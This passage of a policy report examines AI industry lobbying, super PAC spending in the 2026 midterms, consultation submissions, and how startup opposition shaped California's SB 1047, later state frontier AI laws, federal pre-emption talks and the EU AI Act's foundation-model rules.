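Federal records show how much is spent on AI lobbying, but not how much of it comes from application-layer companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports a record $130 million for the whole year. The nine-month figure is equivalent to about $123 million a year, so the two articles probably used similar methods. OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions on federal lobbying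 in the first quarter of 2026, a new high for each.

The $92 million overstates what clients paid lobbying firms for work on AI, because the firms don't have to report how much a client paid for each issue. If a client paid $100,000 for work on taxes, trade and AI, the whole $100,000 counts. The search terms were also broad, including "smart glasses", "internet of things" and "autonomous vehicles". But the total leaves out in-house lobbyists, who do much of the lobbying for Meta, Microsoft and Google.

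Some of the clients were trying to restrain AI companies. The Goodlatte Group represents Disney and the Association of American Publishers on AI, and Holland & Knight works for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the industry. AI companies may also lobby for stricter laws. Bria AI, an Israeli client of Radius Advocacy, endorsed a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm. A large rise in AI lobbying therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large rise in lobbying against regulation.

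The client lists include companies that sell applications, such as Toast, which makes software for restaurants. A single lobbyist can also represent different kinds of companies. Bruce Mehlman, whose firm is a leading one on AI, represents a16z, IBM and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice models. A researcher could sort all the clients by hand into investors, model makers and application-layer companies, but would still not know how much each had spent on AI.

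### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending records show more clearly who paid. Most of the industry's campaign money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, campaigns for light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards.

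*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Dario Amodei among the donors to Public First. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

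| Who pays | Federal lobbying | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | a16z hires outside lobbyists; the amount for AI is unknown | $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future |
| Model makers and their executives | Millions from OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, on all subjects | The Brockmans among the largest donors to Leading the Future; $1 million from Amodei to Public First |
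| Application-layer companies | Toast and others hire lobbyists; the amount for AI is unknown | Perplexity, an AI search company, among the early backers of Leading the Future |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

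Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept one author of a frontier law out of Congress without putting a friendlier candidate in the seat. The defeat may still have frightened other legislators, which was part of the strategy's appeal when the cryptocurrency industry first used it in 2024.

Both networks were much more cautious after the primaries. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

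Stan notes that most of the Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. The losers included Republicans backed by Public First, so the results do not simply show what voters think of light regulation. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a candidate's party probably mattered far more than AI money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that opposition to data centres helped decide key races.

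Overall win rates are a poor measure of such groups' influence, because the groups can back candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI groups. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

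*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found in an early count that cryptocurrency and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of twelve competitive races. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. This is weak evidence about AI money in particular, because cryptocurrency groups supplied $170 million of the two industries' $250 million.

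Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped fund the network, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Application-layer companies may have suffered some of the political damage. Most of them rent their computing and build no data centres, but a startup that sells note-taking software to hospitals could still lose goodwill because voters associate "the AI industry" with a campaign it neither chose nor funded.

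### What companies say in consultations

Companies can also write to governments in their own name, so researchers can find out what these companies want without relying on a coalition. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on the plans that became the AI Act. Excluding private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves reduced the 1,216 responses to 505. Businesses and business associations sent 201 of those.

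Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They rated six compulsory requirements on the same scale, including record-keeping, human oversight and clear rules on liability. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and estimated a typical score for each kind of respondent.

| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for compulsory requirements |
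|---|---|---|
| Businesses and their associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted the least regulation, but they still rated the requirements as more than "important". This suggests that business as a whole did not oppose the Act from the start, although it is easy to support strict rules in general before anybody has drafted them. Businesses from countries with the strongest commercial AI sectors rated the requirements at about 4.1, compared with 4.4 for those from countries with the weakest.

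The study also found that the 52 technology respondents were about 0.4 points less concerned about AI than other businesses, a marginally significant difference. On requirements, they scored 4.06 and other businesses scored 4.22, a gap small enough to be chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology firms wanted equally strict rules, perhaps because they value predictability. A safer reading is that the study found no clear difference, since a real one could easily have gone unnoticed with so few technology firms and most answers near the top of the scale.

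A "technology" company is also not necessarily one that makes foundation models. OpenAI announced its first commercial API on 11 June 2020, three days before the consultation closed, so the industry of companies building products on other companies' models barely existed in its present form. Businesses could also have disagreed widely despite their average score. If, hypothetically, a tenth of them had been model makers averaging 3.0, the other nine-tenths would have averaged about 4.3.

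The wording of the questions is also a problem. Respondents rated only how important a duty was, but disputes between startups and their model suppliers are usually about who bears it. A startup and its supplier could both give "clear liability and safety rules" the highest score while each wanted the other to pay for defects.

Tallberg and colleagues compared individual firms with business associations and found that the firms were slightly less concerned about AI but had similar views on regulation. This is some reason to think that associations don't greatly distort their members' general attitude. But the study compared only averages, and the firms that answered weren't necessarily members of the associations that answered.

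### Evidence and answers in American consultations

Associations and companies write quite different submissions. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) gathered public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing duplicates and short submissions left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses. They used a language model to find every source the commenters cited, then compared comments of equal length.

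Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities cited about 2.4 times as many as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies used comments to overwhelm officials with technical information. They add that companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

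The associations' advantage was mostly legal. They cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did and government documents 2.3 times as often, but cited research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two groups may divide the work, with companies describing their business and associations making the legal case. This supports the coalitions' claim that small companies need somebody to organise them, because a startup without a lawyer would struggle to make the legal case itself.

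Counting citations undervalues what small companies know best. A founder who explains that her company got a new model a month after a rival did gives officials useful evidence without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also dropped 10,452 submissions for being under two pages long. Individuals wrote about 80% of those, but the researchers could not tell who wrote the other 2,125. Most of these were form comments, typically about 110 words long, and some may have come from small businesses with nobody to draft a longer one.

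Few companies respond to consultations, even when their supply of models is at stake. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Firms sent 106 of the 447 responses that Australia published, and the private sector sent 18 of Colombia's 73. The American consultation was the NTIA's 2024 request about open-weight models. Firms sent only 30 of its 326 responses, trade associations sent nine, and individuals sent 241.

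Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments tried hard to reach a wide public, and that officials seemed unresponsive to the comments they received. They were judging how the governments ran the consultations, and a company can still get the result it wants from a badly run one. Hugging Face, for example, got the conclusion it wanted from the NTIA, though the NTIA might have reached it anyway.

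### How far comments change rules

A much larger study, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), did find signs of influence. It collected 42.3 million comments on federal regulations of all kinds from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match comments to the provisions that agencies later changed or added. Agencies had directly adopted the wording of 11% of the matched comments on changed provisions and 26% of those on new ones. These percentages cover only comments already matched to a revision, so the success rate for an ordinary comment is much lower.

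Shared wording is better evidence than a shared conclusion, but a company may also have made the same suggestion in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments mainly to protect their rules in court.

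The American findings also transfer poorly to frontier rules, because the main frontier rules in the United States are state statutes. A federal agency generally has to invite comments on a proposed regulation and consider them, but a legislature has no such obligation. A startup coalition that wants to change a bill has to persuade its sponsor or enough other legislators, and much of that happens in conversations that leave no public record.

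None of these datasets separates companies that make models from companies that build on them. Tran and colleagues put all firms in one category, and Spangher and colleagues use a single group for industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats "industry/business/private sector" as one of three main sources of its more than 60 responses and summarises the feedback without naming anyone.

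A better study could use the more than 10,000 responses that the White House published after its 2025 request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. A researcher could sort the business responses by whether the company trained a foundation model, adapted somebody else's or only built on one, and put investors and associations in separate groups. Sorting the 709 business comments that Tran and colleagues collected would take about three weeks at ten minutes each. Some companies would be hard to place, such as Microsoft, which belongs in several groups, and Cursor, which changed groups when SpaceX bought it.

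## Did startup opposition change American frontier laws?

Startups fought California's SB 1047 harder than they fought any other American frontier bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 and rewrote much of it before the legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Startups and their investors can claim credit for some of the amendments, mostly ones that protected small companies and open models. The evidence that they caused the veto is much weaker, because large companies and members of Congress also wanted the bill vetoed.

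### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost above $10 million.

The cost test was harder to meet. Since 10<sup>26</sup> operations could cost as little as about $14 million, a developer might have used up to seven times that much computing before the bill applied.

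Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

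The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeated violation. For a model whose training computing cost $200 million, the maximum was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeated one.

These provisions imposed no duties on a startup that rented a model. One clause would have helped such startups by voiding any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to a customer in exchange for access to the model. Contracts could still have assigned liability for ordinary claims about a faulty product.

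### Which objections matched the text

Groups representing the largest technology companies opposed the bill from the start, but startups became vocal only in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). On 21 June, Y Combinator published a letter to two committee chairs signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. Luther Lowe called it a "grassroots letter" that founders had produced in less than 48 hours (Gardiner and Korte, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Few signatories can have had time to check the letter's claims against the bill. If they all came from Y Combinator's network of about 5,000 startups, they made up less than 3% of it.

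ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists the main complaints: liability for other people's misuse, a threshold that would go out of date, the "kill switch" and vague wording. Wiener answered on 1 July, and a16z, Engine and the National Venture Capital Association sent their own letters in early August. Readers can check all of these claims against the California State Assembly analysis of the June text.

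The founders' most alarming claim about the bill was wrong. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes their warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill did require developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, and Wiener (2024) pointed out that an incorrect prediction doesn't qualify.

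Chris Lengerich, who founded the startup Context Fund, made a better version of the argument to Bloomberg Law. He said that perjury suits statements about the past, but these statements would be forecasts about a new technology, and a jury might judge them ten years later. That is a good reason to choose a different penalty, but it doesn't suggest that an honest mistake would lead to prison.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) misread the bill when it wrote to Wiener that practically anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The June text counted modified copies as "covered model derivatives", but it put the duties on a "developer", meaning someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing. The firm also wrote that at least three models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning,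 but the makers of the three models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and an early Gemini, had trained them from scratch. The threshold for models trained from scratch was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which, according to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached.

However, the firm had a fair point about cost. The June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so cheaper chips could eventually have brought startups under the law.

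It was also right about the shutdown duty. Wiener wrote that he had amended the bill to make it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. But the June text required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Read literally, the limit applied only to derivatives, so the duty still covered open-weight models that other people had downloaded, which nobody can shut down. In its analysis, the committee told open-source developers not to worry, but its summary of the clause also applied the limit only to derivatives. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which is mostly critical of the bill's opponents, also treats the wording as ambiguous.

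Engine (2024) objected that certifying a model's safety before training it would be "guesswork at best". This was partly right, because developers needed a plan that gave "reasonable assurance" about the finished model and named the tests in advance, but they didn't have to certify an untrained model as safe. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), seems to have worked from an old draft. On 6 August it quoted a test about "hazardous capability" that is absent from the committee's June summary, and it placed the proposed regulator in the wrong department.

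For companies that build on models, the serious objection was that the bill could reduce the supply of open models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports Meta's argument that developers would publish fewer of them if they might be held responsible for everything others did with them. Fortune (2024) quotes an earlier letter in which a16z predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Brookings partly concedes this. People could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities. The effect would have been limited to very capable models, but those are often the ones startups most want.

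Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Newsom vetoed it, but Chinese open models overtook American ones anyway. Other causes were therefore enough to produce the result Stoica feared, whatever effect the bill would have had.

Wiener was also wrong when he told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. Until he removed the power in August, the attorney general could have sought penalties for careless safety practices before any harm occurred.

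### What Wiener changed

Wiener published his last large set of amendments on 15 August. The best guide to them is Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, though Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present Wiener as responsive. Brookings, The Markup and the letters help to show who had asked for which changes.

| Change | Who had pushed for it | Likely effect |
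|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil liability for false statements replaces perjury | Y Combinator, a16z, Lengerich | Small, because perjury convictions are rare |
| Shutdown duty covers only models that the developer controls | Y Combinator, a16z | Downloaded open models are clearly exempt |
| No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning | a16z had complained that there was no cost floor | Exempts nearly all startups permanently |
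| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | a16z, academic critics | A less demanding standard, but one that courts know well |
| No duty to publish uniform prices | Startups and larger companies | Suppliers can go on charging similar customers differently |
| Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Weaker enforcement against the largest makers |
| No new Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, startup critics | An existing agency takes over its main tasks |

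The changes that startups can most plausibly claim credit for mostly exempted them or protected open models. Removing penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm did the most to weaken the bill for the largest developers, and Brookings attributes that change to Anthropic. Wiener was also worried about startups before Y Combinator organised its letter. The June text already included the $100 million floor, which he told the investors he had added to avoid covering startups by accident.

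The pricing change is harder to understand from a customer's point of view. Until it was amended in August, SB 1047 would have required makers of covered models to publish a uniform price schedule and banned unlawful discrimination in price or access. Those provisions were close to the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan now want Congress to pass, and they may have been the most useful part of the bill for a startup that rents its model from a competitor. Calvin says that startups and larger companies had warned about "unintended consequences" but doesn't name the startups. Some may have feared that a uniform price would end their discounts.

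### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024) doesn't mention startups in his veto message, but gives three other main reasons for the veto. He argues that cost and computing power are a poor measure of danger, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objects that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in high-risk settings. Finally, he says a good law needs more empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

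Startups and their allies had made the point about high-risk settings. Engine had asked for rules on "problematic outputs or high-risk applications". A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), an association of technology companies, complained that the bill regulated development instead of misuse.

Newsom's point about small models goes against what startups wanted. Wiener had limited the bill to the most expensive models largely to spare startups, and Newsom considered that limit a defect. A bill rewritten to meet his objection could have covered more startups.

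His demand for evidence most resembles an argument made by Zoe Lofgren, a Californian who was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter on the committee Democrats' website, she urged the state's legislature to set the bill aside because it lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". She and seven other House Democrats then wrote to Newsom on 15 August, according to a later letter from the committee's Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed the bill.

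Large companies were lobbying at the same time. Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote to lawmakers, and OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi in its letter against the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) names OpenAI, Meta, prominent researchers and members of Congress as the bill's opponents before the veto.

The startups are hard to separate from these allies because they often signed the same documents. Engine and Context Fund joined NetChoice and other groups in asking for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The NVCA (2024) sent its own veto request on 12 September, after the text was final. It still complained of "significant liability risks" for the whole AI industry and didn't mention the clause that stopped developers from passing liability to their customers.

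Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even if no startup had opposed it. By early June, two weeks before the Y Combinator letter, he had signalled that he would reject bills that regulated AI too heavily. The state's largest AI companies and senior members of his own party then gave him reasons to reject this one. Without startup opposition, Wiener would also have had less reason to soften the bill, and a stricter version would have been easier to veto.

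There is a reasonable case that startup opposition mattered. Large companies said that the bill would hurt startups, which would have been much less convincing if startups had been silent or in favour. A politician's public reason for a veto may also differ from the real one. Startup opposition may have made the veto easier to defend, but nothing in the record shows that it caused the veto.

### The laws that followed

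After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework. Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as much narrower than the vetoed bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026. The table draws on *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

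| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, with a link to New York | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Main duties fall on | All developers of covered models | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
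| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care; the state can seek damages | No new duty of care | No new duty of care | No new duty of care |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No | No |
| Shutdown duty | Yes, for models the developer controls | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
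| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

(The three later laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens death or serious injury. Levi and colleagues say that New York also has a $100 million cost test, but Gluck's section-by-section chart shows none in the amended law.)

Startups had asked California to drop the shutdown duty and the broad liability, and the later laws contain neither. But OpenAI and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed it. Wiener's office says in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 enacts the expert group's recommendations. Startups were one of several influences, and probably not the largest.

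New York seems to have dropped its ban on releasing models that posed certain risks mainly because California no longer had such a ban to match. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included the ban, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Hochul aligned the Act with California's before signing it six months later, and Gluck lists no such ban in the signed version.

Other changes don't match what the startups asked for. None of a16z, Engine or the NVCA had complained about the 72-hour deadline that SB 53 extended to 15 days. California also widened the law in one respect by dropping the $100 million cost test. SB 1047 would not have covered a startup that spent $40 million on computing to train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but SB 53 requires that startup to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents.

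The penalties fell much further than a startup would have needed, and the largest developers gained most from the change. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for one model would have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

Illinois then restored the yearly audit. From 2028, an outside auditor must check whether each large developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Audits were one of the two measures that worried Engine most, but the state House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed President Trump's threats against state AI laws (Fortune, 2026).

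The vote suggests that exempting startups makes strict rules for the largest companies easier to pass. A legislator in Illinois could support audits without imposing one on any company with revenue below $500 million. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states' laws look intentionally coordinated. If so, Illinois was adding to what California and New York had done, and the startups' 2024 campaign delayed the audits by two years at most.

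### The campaign for pre-emption

Groups that speak for startups have had less success replacing state laws with a national one. In 2024 Engine told Wiener that national standards were clearer and easier for startups to follow, and a16z and AIN have since asked Congress for a national standard.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed later that year, and Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes the framework that the White House published in March 2026, which called for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard in place of state regulation.

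The moratorium's terms favored companies that build on models. It would have displaced state AI rules on hiring, lending and health care as well as frontier laws, without imposing federal duties in exchange. Displacing only frontier laws would help these companies much less, because those laws hardly apply to them. A startup that sells hiring software would save more if Colorado's law were displaced than if SB 53 were.

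Later proposals to displace state laws included more federal regulation in return. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's frontier rules closely followed those of the three states. LawAI adds that the draft included independent audits and $100 million a year for the federal centre that would oversee them. The national standard that startups had asked for would have extended Illinois's audit requirement to the whole country.

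The Senate's negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and displace state AI laws. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that federal courts would also have a role.

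This is close to the core of Wiener's bill, SB 1047. The bill also included a duty of care and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and startups had helped to campaign against both. Two years later, senators from both parties were discussing these provisions among the concessions to be made in exchange for federal pre-emption of state laws.

The startup groups' published positions suggest they would disagree about such a bargain. Engine wants strong pre-emption but no new regulator, so it would like one half of the Senate draft and probably dislike the other. AIN's request for a national policy on model design is broad enough to cover most of the draft. Companies that lost access to Fable 5 in June have a more practical reason to be careful, because a power to block models could interrupt their access again.

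The bargain was already in trouble in September. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported that negotiators disagreed over how far their bill should go, although it was still the one most likely to advance that year. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill by Obernolte and Trahan. Safety advocates objected strongly, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

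By early December Congress had not overridden any of the three state laws. Bills that it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Their sponsors will then have to start again with Democrats in control of both houses and Trump still able to veto. Pre-emption without safety duties now looks unlikely, since it would need Democratic votes.

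## Did startup opposition change the EU AI Act?

Two young European companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, probably did more to soften the EU's rules for foundation models than any startup did to soften California's. But both train models, so their success in 2023 shows what a small model maker can do with government support and is poor evidence about companies that build on models. Companies that build on models gained more in July 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk products.

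### Binding duties or a code of conduct

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on all makers of foundation models. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that a foundation model would not count as high-risk by default. Makers would have had to reduce risks to fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, examine their training data for bias, and register each model in an EU database. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, they would also have had to give companies that built on their models "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use".

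American companies had lobbied hard against such duties, but the Parliament made its text stricter anyway. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, counts 67 recorded lobbying meetings in March 2023, the busiest month of the campaign. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four meetings with members of the Parliament.

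Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states then had to agree on a final law. In October the Spanish government, which chaired the member states' side, proposed stricter duties for the most capable models than for the rest. France, Germany and Italy objected, and on 18 November they circulated a counter-proposal, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

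The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each maker would have to publish a model card, which might include the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. Makers would face no penalties at first. If they repeatedly broke the code without correcting the breaches, the EU could introduce penalties after a period of observation and an impact assessment. The governments also opposed dividing models into two tiers.

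A startup that sells hiring software would have received useful information under either plan. The plans differed more in what would happen if its model supplier provided no information. The three governments wanted companies to have an easy way to report a supplier that broke the code, but for some time the most serious consequence of a report would have been publicity.

An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The Parliament still wanted the rules in the law itself. In mid-November one of its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei, said delegating them to a later body was "not the desired scenario". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* concluded that a tiered compromise seemed, for the moment, to be getting less likely.

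### What the negotiators agreed in December

The final talks lasted more than 37 hours, and the negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in the first 22. They announced the deal around midnight on 8 December.

| | Parliament, June | France, Germany and Italy, November | Agreement, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding duties | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with codes to help makers comply |
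| Duties for all makers | Risk reduction, data checks, documentation, registration | Model cards | Documentation, copyright rules, a summary of training content |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None based on capability | None | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |

Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) took nearly the opposite view. In an article on "Trojan horses", it argued that startups had helped Big Tech gut the law. It complained that negotiators had deleted most of the binding obligations the Parliament wanted and left only transparency rules for most models.

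Both accounts are partly right. The three governments lost on legal form, tiers and penalties. A maker that breaks the rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The governments did much better on the requirements for ordinary models. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) called these minimum standards "extremely weak".

The AI Act's upper tier applies stricter duties by default to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that only GPT-4 qualified, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models. According to Wang, the European Commission's compromise text of 20 November had set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, and negotiators lowered it to 10<sup>25</sup> in December. The higher threshold would have been better for model makers.

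### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha contributed

Corporate Europe Observatory's article ends with a campaigner's warning about sacrificing rules to corporate profits, but it also gives specific evidence of AI startups' access to officials. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a retreat of the whole German cabinet in August. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital policy department little more than two months after the company was founded.

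Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the French minister responsible for digital policy. In 2022, while still in office, he said Europe needed more AI regulation. A year later, he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would harm competitiveness. His shares in Mistral have reportedly earned him €23 million.

Both firms argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared foundation models to the programming language C, which nobody restricts even though people write malware in it. Perault later made the same argument for a16z, using the analogy of a hammer. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, also said that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" (quoted in The Decoder).

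The meetings and the similar wording are good evidence that the two firms influenced their governments. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that was not campaigning on the issue, also attributed the three governments' position to pressure from domestic AI companies. France's change of direction is consistent with this too. It proposed much stricter rules for general-purpose AI in June 2022, while it chaired the member states, though a country in the chair often drafts for the others as well as for itself.

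But the governments had reasons of their own. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an internal memo from April 2023, before most of these meetings, in which the German economy ministry discussed how to make itself "visible" in AI. The ministry may therefore have been looking for a national champion to support. Italy also signed the joint paper, though Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian company that played a comparable part.

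After the deal, Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable" and Andrulis said it was "fine". These remarks show that both found the result acceptable, but not that they caused it, and Mensch had lost the argument about engines.

### Why small firms might succeed where Google failed

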